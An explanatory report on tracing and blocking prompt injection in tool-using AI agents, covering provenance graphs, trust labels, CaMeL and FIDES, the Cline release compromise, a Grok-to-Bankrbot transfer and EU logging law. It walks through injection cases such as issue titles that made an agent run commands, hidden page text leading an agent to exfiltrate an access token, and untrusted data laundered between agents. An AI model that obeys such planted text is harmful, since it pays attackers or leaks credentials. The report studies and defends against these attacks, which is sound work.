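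Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem. At τ = 0, moving the value alone turned an "allow" into a "flag" in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. A threshold low enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

The same pattern appeared in benchmark tasks that contained no attack. The request had more influence than outside text in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to find the value with a tool.

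AttriGuard does not use this score, so Ahad and colleagues followed its decisions separately. They put 240 authorized and 240 unauthorized calls through its whole process:

| Stage | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically because the rerun made an identical call | 70 (29.2%) | 138 (57.5%) |
| Went to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Judging model blocked the call | 112 (66.3% of those it judged) | 86 (85.1% of those it judged) |
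| Blocked overall | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judging model was stricter with unauthorized calls, but most of them never reached it because the rerun had made identical calls, so AttriGuard let them through. The calls may have matched because the agent still reads the attacker's chosen recipient during the rerun, only in milder wording, but Ahad and colleagues do not establish why. Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorized calls 10.8 percentage points less often than authorized ones. That difference could be chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often. The data therefore don't establish that AttriGuard blocks unauthorized calls less often than authorized ones, and they show no clear sign that it blocks them more often.

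### How far the audit counts against the defences

CausalArmor's code was not public, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its measure from the published formula. They checked that the rebuilt system performed roughly as reported, but some details may differ from the original. The researchers also chose the unauthorized actions themselves and had the models score them, so the results don't show how often an agent would take such actions. The 24 constructed cases also can't establish how common false alarms are in everyday use.

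When CausalArmor flags a payment, it cleans the text and lets the agent try again rather than cancelling the payment. If the cleaning model keeps Alice's account number, the payment still goes through. In the rebuilt system, false alarms added about 2.4 seconds of cleaning. Ahad and colleagues do not claim that these false alarms made tasks fail, but false alarms may sometimes do so. In Zhang and colleagues' test with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 85.6% of harmless tasks without CausalArmor and 69.1% with it.

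The audit's own live test, which let agents continue after a block, offers some evidence in AttriGuard's favor. Across 14 tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard cut unauthorized outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. The researchers had predicted that conflicting text would make AttriGuard more likely to prevent the outcome the user had authorized, but they found the opposite. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, the agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs. But when AttriGuard blocked an authorized call, the user lost the authorized outcome in all 9 runs.

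A defence doesn't have to recognise authority to be useful. Attacks usually need outside text to have an unusual influence on the agent, so reacting to that influence can stop many of them with tolerable drawbacks. The researchers who developed this method acknowledge that it becomes less reliable as users delegate more. They argue that the causal finding is still correct in such cases, but that it can't establish whether the delegated content is genuine.

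That is a good reason to use influence tests to prevent attacks, but a much weaker reason to use them afterwards to decide whether a payment was authorized. An investigator who finds that an email influenced the agent's action more than the user's request did has learned where to look, but the same finding would be normal if the agent had legitimately looked up information in the email.

### What a test of authority needs

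To judge authority, an investigator has to know what the principal decided and what they left open. In the invoice case, the company's instructions settle some details of the transfer but not others:

| Detail | What the company decided | When the detail is authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay | Pay the invoice | The order comes from the company |
| Amount | $40,000 | The amount matches |
| Payee | The supplier | The money goes to the supplier, not someone posing as it |
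| Account number | Left open | The account belongs to the supplier |

The last column can't be filled in from an influence score. If the genuine invoice had supplied the account number, it might have had as much influence on the transfer as the attacker's message did. The two differ in who owns the account, and the run doesn't contain that information.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) shows how software can partly check whether an agent's action was authorized. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tools, effects and budgets, along with the permitted sources for each detail. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. Tool results can supply data but can never create a permission. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill file, ToolFence allows a payment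 to the account in that file but blocks an identical payment if the account details came from anywhere else. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-Max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 2.0 percentage points.

Outside text may contain instructions that the agent should follow. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site then displays an instruction to fetch a code from the user's mailbox and enter it. An agent that ignored every outside instruction could not complete the task. ToolFence instead checks whether the user's request permits each step, and a separate model reviews necessary steps missing from the initial list of steps.

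But a permitted source can contain false information. If an attacker can edit the bill file, the agent may find a false account number in the same file the user told it to use. AgentSentry has a similar weakness. Of 19 specially designed attacks that worked on an undefended agent, two also got past AgentSentry, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a run does not show whether a plausible value is true.

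Influence still matters after authority has been checked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limiting authority without accounting for untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause of prompt injection. In Louck and colleagues' shopping experiments, for example, an investigator would have to examine influence to discover that a false claim had prompted a permitted purchase.

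### When the user delegates a choice in vague words

When a user delegates a task, some of the details left to the agent are facts and others are choices. An agent told to "Pay Alice" has to find a number that is either right or wrong. If the user says "Book somewhere nice for dinner", many restaurants would be acceptable, so a restaurant's website can legitimately influence where the agent books, even though the user never said how much weight to give it.

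Delegated choices are easier to judge when their limits are clear. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but nothing on the page can authorize an email to Carol. Someone who translated the page so that the email went to Bob would have influenced the action, but the agent would still have followed the user's rule.

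A user may tell an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit. If an attacker adds an item, the user's instruction seems to authorize it. AttriGuard's tests excluded such cases. Together with attacks that affect only written answers, they made up 62 of 944 attack instances.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions precisely. The file contains a notice of a rent increase of 100 and a planted instruction to transfer money to a stranger. Kim and colleagues treat updating the rent payment as the user's wish and the transfer as an attack. That is surely right, but the user's literal words cover both. Telling them apart requires assuming that the user meant to defer to the landlord, not to anyone who could write to the file. A forged rent increase of 500 would be harder to catch,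 because it would look like the kind of instruction the user expected.

Smaller additions can be ambiguous too. All the adaptive attacks that beat AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The successful text only suggested that the site had more information, and the visit could pass as research for the user's task. It is debatable whether a user who asks for help with a task authorizes the agent to visit any page that might be relevant.

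*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that an agent infer helpful steps without inventing new authority. This is a sensible rule, but people disagree about which steps require new authority. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer science students whether an agent should take each of 156 proposed actions, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79 actions, and on 7 each student gave a different answer.

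People were often willing to let an agent go beyond the literal request. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or only to check the calendar for conflicts, and the agent proposes moving the meeting both times. Across 12 such pairs, 80.6% of votes were for acting when the user had requested the action, and 52.8% when they had not. The ten AI models were much stricter. Their rates of choosing to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user had not requested the action. An investigator who asks what a reasonable user would have authorized may therefore get different answers from different people, and different ones from a model.

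Test designers can avoid this ambiguity by writing down in advance what the user authorizes. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives each task an "authorization contract" that clarifies what the user wants and lists actions the user does not authorize. A simulated user answers the agent's questions from that contract and never extends it. Real users rarely write such a contract. If an investigator has to reconstruct one after a loss, the user has a reason to remember narrower limits than they had in mind at the time.

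An agent can settle some doubts by asking before it acts. The survey recommends that a request for confirmation describe the action's effect, such as who will receive an email and what is attached, instead of just asking whether to continue. For the invoice, a useful request would state the new account number and that it differs from the one on record. But agents may not ask often enough. Every model that Pochampally tested asked less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

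Explicit rules helped considerably. When Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that determined the right decision, they chose correctly at least 97.3% of the time. A company that wants its agent to question new bank details should give it a written rule in advance, for example one requiring approval for any account not in the company's supplier register.

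## Tracking where data came from through the pipeline

A rule requiring approval for any account outside the supplier register works only if the software tracks where each account number came from. *Provenance* is a record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way.

An action's provenance can include inputs that did not affect it. In the invoice case, the email-reading agent read both the genuine invoice and the attacker's message before it answered, so both are in the provenance of the account number it passed on. If an investigator deletes the invoice and replays the run, the agent will probably still pass on the attacker's number. Investigators can therefore use provenance to list the inputs that may have affected an action, then replay the run without each one to see which did.

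*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. It explains that a log can show directly that a step used a document, but even a more detailed log can't show that the step depended on it, because that is a claim about what would have happened without the document. The survey therefore favors spending an audit budget on the ability to replay runs rather than on finer logs. It also distinguishes dependence from support, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

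### Working backwards from a suspicious event

Security investigators had this problem long before language models. Samuel King and Peter Chen built a tool called BackTracker in 2003 to help administrators find out how an intruder got into a computer. While the computer runs, BackTracker logs events in which one thing affects another, such as a program starting a second program, reading a file or writing one. When an administrator later notices something wrong, BackTracker builds a graph backwards from it:

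1. It starts the graph with the suspicious file or program and the time by which the administrator knows it was bad.
2. It reads the log from the latest event to the earliest.
3. If an event affected something already in the graph, and did so early enough to matter, BackTracker adds the source of that event and an arrow from it.
4. It skips all other events and continues to the beginning of the log.

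Suppose a program reads one file at 9:00, writes the suspicious file at 9:05 and reads another file at 9:10. The graph includes the file read at 9:00 but not the one read at 9:10, which was too late to affect the suspicious file. In a real attack on a decoy machine, the graph led from a strange running program back through a download and a command shell to the web server the intruder had used to get in.

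BackTracker treats each running program as a single object. It doesn't track which inputs went into a particular output, so it links each output to all the program's earlier inputs. This does little harm if the program runs for a second and reads two files. But a mail program that stays open all day may read 500 messages and then save one file. The graph will connect that file to all 500 messages, and to whatever produced each of them. Security researchers call this *dependency explosion*. *Minos* (2026), which uses a team of AI agents to trace attacks, lists two later remedies, giving some dependencies more weight than others and compressing the graph. These make the graph easier to read but don't show what happened inside the program.

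A language model with one long context has the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the model processes its context as a stream of tokens that may mix several sources, and that someone has to decide which parts to track separately. If an agent has read 40 emails before it orders a payment, a cautious record has to link the payment to all 40.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) mentions one way to shorten the list. Software estimates which messages influenced the model's answer, then has the model answer again with only those messages in its context. The new answer can't depend on the other messages because they weren't in the context when the model generated it.

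### Trust labels

Tracking provenance can also help stop an action before it happens. *Information-flow control* labels each piece of data and derives a label for everything made from it. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which limit where sensitive data may go, from integrity labels, which record how far to trust the data. Integrity labels matter more for actions induced by another system's output.

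The simplest scheme that Costa and colleagues describe has two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The symbol ⊔ means combining two labels:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. Before a consequential tool call *f* with details *a*₁ to *aₙ*, ordinary code checks that

label(*f*) ⊔ label(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*aₙ*) = T

Here label(*f*) is the label of the decision to call that tool. If the result is U, the code refuses the call, however persuasive the text in the agent's context is. In the invoice case, the labels would spread like this:

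| Step | What goes into it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks for the $40,000 payment | The company's own words | T |
| The purchasing agent asks for the bank details | The company's request | T |
| The mailbox search returns two messages | Text that any outsider could have sent | U |
| The email-reading agent answers with an account number | A trusted question and untrusted messages | U |
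| The purchasing agent orders the transfer | A trusted request and an untrusted answer | U |

The check blocks the attacker's transfer, but it would also block the honest payment. The labels would be the same if the mailbox had held only the genuine invoice, because a trust label depends on who could have written the data, not on whether the data is true. Even the amount ends up untrusted, although the company set it, because the purchasing agent wrote the whole order after reading the answer.

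Costa and colleagues also describe a more informative label, the set of people who could have written the data. When two pieces of data are combined, the result's label combines both sets. An account number from the supplier register might have the label {accounts staff}, and one from the mailbox might have {anyone}. The deployer can then allow payments to account numbers that only the accounts staff could have entered.

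### FIDES and CaMeL

Two designs from 2025 are meant to keep one untrusted message from tainting everything the agent does afterwards. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split the work between a planning model, which chooses the actions without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but can't call tools.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns text that would make the planning model's context less trusted, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without processing the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the planning model can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A deployer may decide to trust a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text,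 because an attacker can control only one bit of information through it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program before any untrusted data arrives. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from which sources and checks the deployer's policy at each tool call. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps to the program.

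For the invoice, either design would lead to a plan such as "get the account number from the email-reading agent, then pay $40,000 to it". The attacker's message could not raise the amount or add a second payment. Each part of the order would also keep its own label:

- decision to pay: T
- amount: T
- account number: U

The account number still comes from the attacker. If the deployer's policy accepts untrusted account numbers, the attacker gets the money, and if it rejects them, the agent can't pay any supplier whose details arrive by email. But the labels show that the account number is the only detail of the payment the company didn't specify, so the deployer can require a check on that alone.

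### What later tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack and completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more with GPT-4o as the model and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. When the researchers turned off the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the planning model was not enough by itself.

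CaMeL has also proved hard to attack, but agents using it left most of their tasks unfinished in two studies. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), an average of 1.3% of attacks succeeded against it across five models, and its agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, and its agents completed 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence in that test, 7.5% of attacks succeeded but agents completed 90% of tasks. A deployer might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for sorting mail and CaMeL for moving money, where a successful attack could do more harm.

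Most of the unfinished tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments failed because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed a step the program didn't include. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

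These experiments ran CaMeL without any policies on what data a tool may receive. Such policies would be essential in the invoice case, where the attack changes a detail but not the plan. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

The loss also depends on how a deployer divides the work among agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different arrangements without running any language model and found that giving sensitive tools to a few specific agents can reduce the loss. Token use depends on the system's design. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen, CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens and FIDES added 29.6 times, because FIDES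 resends the whole history to the planning model at every step.

Garby and colleagues also describe a gap in CaMeL's tracking that involves steps a program skips. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and then removes the mark if the balance is low. CaMeL makes the mark secret only if the program runs the line that removes it. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, and the mark stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the same gap can leave a value labelled as trusted when it depends on untrusted data. To close the gap, Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language with computer-checked proofs that labels follow the data. An agent written in it resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 runs and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies.

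FIDES can flag data that did not influence an action and miss data that did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares it with NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for influence even where a model has reworded the text. In 140 cases where untrusted data had not reached the action, FIDES wrongly flagged 94 and NeuroTaint 1. In 40 cases where untrusted data had affected the action only indirectly, by changing which step the agent took, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed 3. However, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 cases designed to test it with several sources or overlapping topics, while FIDES did so in 9. An investigator with two emails about the same supplier should therefore not rely on similar wording to decide which one the agent used.

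### Graphs of a whole run

Some attacks consist of steps that each look harmless. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on the code-sharing site GitLab. The page contains hidden instructions to create an access token and send it to an outside address. The agent opens the settings, finds the token page, creates a token, builds a web request and sends it, all of which agents also do in legitimate work.

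*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* presents CausalTrace, a system that turns the record of a run into a structural causal model. It connects two steps if data passed between them, one transferred trust to the other, or one made the other possible. It uses the model to work out whether the harm would have occurred if the injection had been blocked. It also follows the model's graph in both directions to recover the whole chain from the injected text to the harm. The paper reports better detection than methods that look for suspicious content, with few extra model calls.

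CausalTrace gets its answer from a graph, so a missing or false connection can make the answer wrong. An investigator should check an important result by replaying the run. The method also looks for outside content that leads to a sensitive action the user never requested. This fits the stolen token case well, but the invoice case is harder because the company did request a payment and expected the account number to come from outside.

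Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, build a provenance graph that goes down to the individual details of each tool call. For every detail, the agent reports where the value came from and whether it copied the value, derived it or generated it. Agent-Sentry then makes up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the pattern of sources and earlier actions with patterns from past runs. It allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided.
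2. For undecided calls, ordinary code checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appeared in earlier legitimate runs or come from a trusted source.
3. If doubt remains, a language model compares the call with the user's request and short extracts from the untrusted sources.

Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and a related benchmark. However, some of its evidence comes from the agent it guards, which could report a false source if it has been injected. Sequeira and colleagues partly address this by searching the untrusted text for each value. This catches an agent that attributes an account number to the user after copying it from an email.

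The invoice case would probably get past all of these checks even if every reported source were correct. The attacker's account number is new, so the call would reach the language model in the final check. That model checks for commands or claims of authority where they don't belong, and an ordinary notice of new bank details contains neither. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their system won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in it.

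Results like these measure how many attacks a system stops, not whether its provenance graph is correct. Wang and colleagues' survey considers four possible measures of the graph itself and concludes that none is ready to use:

| Measure | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trace completeness | How much of what happened is in the record | Nobody can count unrecorded events without a fuller record for comparison |
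| Dependency coverage | How many real dependencies the graph contains | Each possible dependency needs its own replay |
| Temporal consistency | Whether the recorded times make sense together | No agreed definition, though this needs no outside evidence |
| Provenance accuracy | Whether the recorded connections are right | Careful people can draw different graphs of the same run |

None of the 25 benchmark entries in Wang and colleagues' survey tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action. The survey doesn't cover every benchmark, so such a benchmark may exist elsewhere. For now, an investigator who presents a provenance graph can explain how the software built the graph but can't cite an accepted error rate for it.

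### How labels disappear between agents

A label protects an action only if it stays with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that data can easily lose its label, even when every agent in a system runs CaMeL. In their test, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. One agent fetches the applicants' details from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent has the details summarised and sends the summary in a message to a third agent, which handles notifications. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so it plans both the Slack message and the attacker's email.

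Each agent followed its own rules, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that in any system with several agents in a hierarchy and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan, assuming the agents can pass results on freely.

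The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which must not contain anything from a tool's result. The other carries data with its provenance attached, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read that data. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points.

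Data can also lose its source label when it is stored. If the purchasing agent saves the attacker's account number in the supplier register, a later run may read it back as a trusted company record. The agent's memory therefore has to keep the source along with the number. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called GAAP that keeps a history across tasks of what data an agent has disclosed.

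The Grok transfer followed the same pattern as the Slack test, but in public and across two companies. The attacker's post was untrusted text. X published Grok's translation of it under Grok's name, and Bankrbot treated the account holder as the translation's author.

If one company had deployed both agents, it could have kept the label by running them under the same interpreter, but neither xAI nor Bankr could do that alone. Even multi-CaMeL assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave systems of equal, independent agents to future work.

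### What a shared record could carry

W3C PROV, a standard from the body that sets standards for the web, offers a common vocabulary for such records. It describes *entities*, such as documents, the *activities* that use or produce them, and the *agents* responsible, who may be people, organisations or software. A record of the Grok transfer could contain three statements:

- the attacker's account wrote the Morse code post;
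- Grok's translation used that post and produced the reply;
- the reply's content derives from the post.

Wang and colleagues' survey describes PROV-AGENT, an extension that adds prompts, model responses and tool calls to provenance records. If xAI had attached a record like this to Grok's reply, Bankrbot could have used a simple rule to refuse any order whose content came from someone other than the wallet's holder.

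xAI could also sign the record together with the reply. Bankrbot could then check that the record came from xAI's key and that nobody had changed it or attached it to another message. The signature would not make the record true. If Grok's model had written the statement about where the content came from, the attacker's text might have influenced that statement as well. A safer source is the program around the model, which can list every post that was in Grok's context. That list would be reliable but broad, as in BackTracker's graphs.

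A broad list would have been enough to stop the Grok transfer, but Bankrbot would also have had to refuse nearly every other order from Grok. Grok's replies on X normally answer somebody's post, so almost all of them would have a stranger's text in their history. Bankrbot's earlier rule to ignore Grok's replies already had the same effect. A receiving system can get much of this protection without a shared format if it treats unlabelled text from another company's model as untrusted.

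Shared provenance is more useful when some outside data should get through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from a known maintainer, could justify less restrictive labels. A supplier could likewise sign its bank details with a key that the company recorded when the two began doing business. The email-reading agent would have to pass on the signed statement unchanged, because a summary would not match the signature. The program around the purchasing agent could then verify the statement and label the account number as the supplier's own. The attacker's message would fail that check, and the company would still pay the genuine invoice.

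## What can be proved after the event

A company that checks its supplier's signed bank details can catch a false account number before it pays. After a loss, an investigator has only the records that somebody kept. If someone has emptied the mailbox, or the agent logged only its final answer, it may be impossible to prove that an email caused a payment, even if it did. The same log may be enough in a civil court, which usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, but not in a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

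### The Cline release of 17 February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. One version is available from npm, a public registry of software packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a valid publishing token to release version 2.3.0 there. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the package contained one added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, alongside Cline. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) compared the package with the previous release and found that only the added line and the version number differed. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counted roughly 4,000 downloads, though a download doesn't always lead to an installation.

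The suspected route began with another AI agent, Claude, which Cline had set up in December 2025 to sort the issues, or problem reports, filed on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, its title went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. Claude's job could not change the code, but it shared a cache of files with the nightly release job, which had access to the publishing tokens. Someone who steered Claude could therefore plant files in the cache and collect the tokens when the release job used those files.

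In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) tested the start of this route on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. For the later steps, he relied on a technique that had worked in his earlier research. He reported the problem privately on 1 January, got no useful reply and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked them all. The emailer was right about the npm token, which suggests that they had it but doesn't show how they got it.

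*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) found that somebody had tried the attack route on Cline's real repository on 28 January. An account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation filed an issue whose title contained instructions for Claude. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but an independent public archive kept the original title. Bargury could not recover the script files that the attack depended on.

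| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with a valid token | npm's records and Cline's account | Firm |
| Cline had failed to revoke that token | Cline's own admission | Firm |
| An issue title could make Claude run commands | Khan's tests on a copy | Firm for the copy |
| Somebody tried this on the real repository | The archived issue title | Strong |
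| The attempt led to the theft of the token | Suspicious failures in the nightly job from 31 January to 3 February | Probable but unconfirmed |
| The person who filed the issue published version 2.3.0 | No direct evidence | Unproven |

Published accounts differ widely in their confidence about the theft. SafeDep says the exact method "has not been publicly confirmed", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) describes the route as "reportedly exploited". The Hacker News (2026) reports that nobody knows who was responsible, but also that the route Khan described "is exactly what happened". Bargury's report attributes with high confidence both the theft and the release to the account that filed the issue. The investigation's working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rate confidence in the link between that account and the release as low. The lower rating fits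 the evidence better, since a thief could have passed the token to someone else.

The best-proved cause is therefore Cline's mistake in replacing its tokens. If Cline had revoked the right one, nobody could have used it on 17 February, however they had obtained it. Proving whether an AI agent's action led to the theft is harder. Claude's log for the 28 January issue could settle much of this, because the issue's title contained an instruction to install a particular version of some code. If the log showed that Claude installed it, an investigator would hardly need a replay to conclude that the title had caused the installation.

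The registry's records are good evidence that version 2.3.0 bypassed Cline's automated build system, but they don't identify who published it. Likhith reports that earlier releases carried a signed statement linking each package to that system. Version 2.3.0 had no such statement and came from an ordinary Cline account, and a monitoring service noticed this within 14 minutes. It is unclear how consistently Cline had used the signed statements, because it listed the move to the publishing method that produces them among its fixes after the incident.

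### What an investigator needs

To test whether an input caused an action, an investigator needs more than a list of the agent's tool calls:

- **Full inputs:** the exact text that the model received, including its standing instructions.
- **Tool results:** what each tool returned at the time, because web pages and files can change or disappear.
- **Model version:** the model and settings that produced each answer.
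- **Sampling randomness:** the random draws behind the model's choice of words.
- **Permissions in force:** what the agent could do, including indirectly. A list of Claude's permissions at Cline would have shown read-only access to the code but not the danger of the shared cache.
- **A tamper-evident order of events:** a sequence that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.

A hash chain can provide the last of these. The logging program computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

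*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, entry*ᵢ*)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. Whoever owns the log could still recompute those hashes, so the program should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that the program never recorded. An investigator can look for missing events by comparing the log with records that someone else controls, such as the bank's list of payments or the archive that kept the deleted GitHub issue.

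### Why a hosted model may not replay exactly

An investigator with a complete log may still be unable to reproduce a run on a model that another company hosts. The server usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round as they calculate, so a different order can give a slightly different result. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later word depends on that choice.

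In the test of 1,000 identical prompts that Mahale cites, the answers were all the same until the 103rd token. Software designed to give the same result for any batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. But a customer usually can't choose the software on a provider's servers, and a change of graphics processor or software version can bring the differences back. The provider may also have retired the model by the time of a dispute.

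Mahale therefore recommends ignoring any effect smaller than the mismatch between unaltered replays and the original run. Suppose unaltered replays of the invoice case pay the attacker 95% of the time. If deleting an unrelated email lowers the rate to 93%, the investigator shouldn't attribute the difference to that email. If deleting the attacker's message lowers the rate to zero, the imperfect replay hardly matters, because the drop is far larger than the 5-point mismatch.

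### Mahale's traceability specification

Mahale sets out twelve requirements for a record that would support causal attribution:

| Requirement | What to record or do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Order | Identify the run, number its steps and link each to the step whose output it used | A replay needs to know what came before each step |
| R2: Step type | Label each step as a model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read, memory write or branch | The type determines which changes an investigator can test |
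| R3: Content | Keep every input and output, or keep its hash and make the content retrievable | Nobody can check a later reconstruction without the original |
| R4: Outcome | Score the result with a fixed, recorded rule that uses no model | A model's scoring would add its own variation |
| R5: Randomness | Record the key for each random draw, which must depend only on the run, step and repetition | An altered replay can reuse the original draws |
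| R6: Probabilities | Keep the model's probabilities when it chose its words, or an adequate summary | The investigator can match the two runs more closely |
| R7: Server | Record the model, software and hardware versions, and whether batch size affects results | This separates changes in the agent from changes in the server |
| R8: Tool effects | Declare whether each tool has side effects and whether they are reversible | A replay must not send real money |
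| R9: Outside data | Save what each tool read and when | The replay must start from the same facts |
| R10: Retention | Keep the run's record as long as the system's technical documentation | A dispute may begin after an ordinary log has expired |
| R11: Several companies | Make one company answerable for the whole record, or share an identifier and list who holds each part | Otherwise nobody may be able to reassemble the run |
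| R12: Signed effects | Report whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a ratio was undefined | A percentage can mislead when effects oppose each other |

The first four requirements let an investigator reconstruct a run, which Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already allow. R5 to R9 make it possible to replay the run with one change, and the last three help other people challenge the result. R5 requires no extra resources if the developer plans for it, but it can't be added afterwards. R6 requires the most resources. Attribution is still possible without it, but the estimates are less precise.

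No company can satisfy R11 alone. In the Cline case, the evidence is spread across at least Cline, GitHub and npm, and the attacker controlled some of the missing files. The specification also doesn't require a record of the permissions in force or of what the principal authorized. A record that met all twelve requirements could therefore prove that an email caused the $40,000 payment without showing whether the company had allowed the agent that read the email to choose the account. Nobody has yet tried the specification on a live system, so its costs have only been estimated.

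### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some logging, but much less than Mahale proposes. Its logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy. Paying invoices and sorting software issues are not on that list, so the rules would not ordinarily cover the purchasing agent or Cline's use of Claude.

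Covered systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Mahale points out that Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so a credit-scoring company could comply and still be unable to tell which step decided an application. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and technical documentation for ten years. A technical standard may add detail, and a draft was open for comment until August 2026.

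These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety laws. Its recitals cite delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not how the system produced its output. Someone refused a loan could therefore get a proper explanation without learning which document or step led to the refusal.

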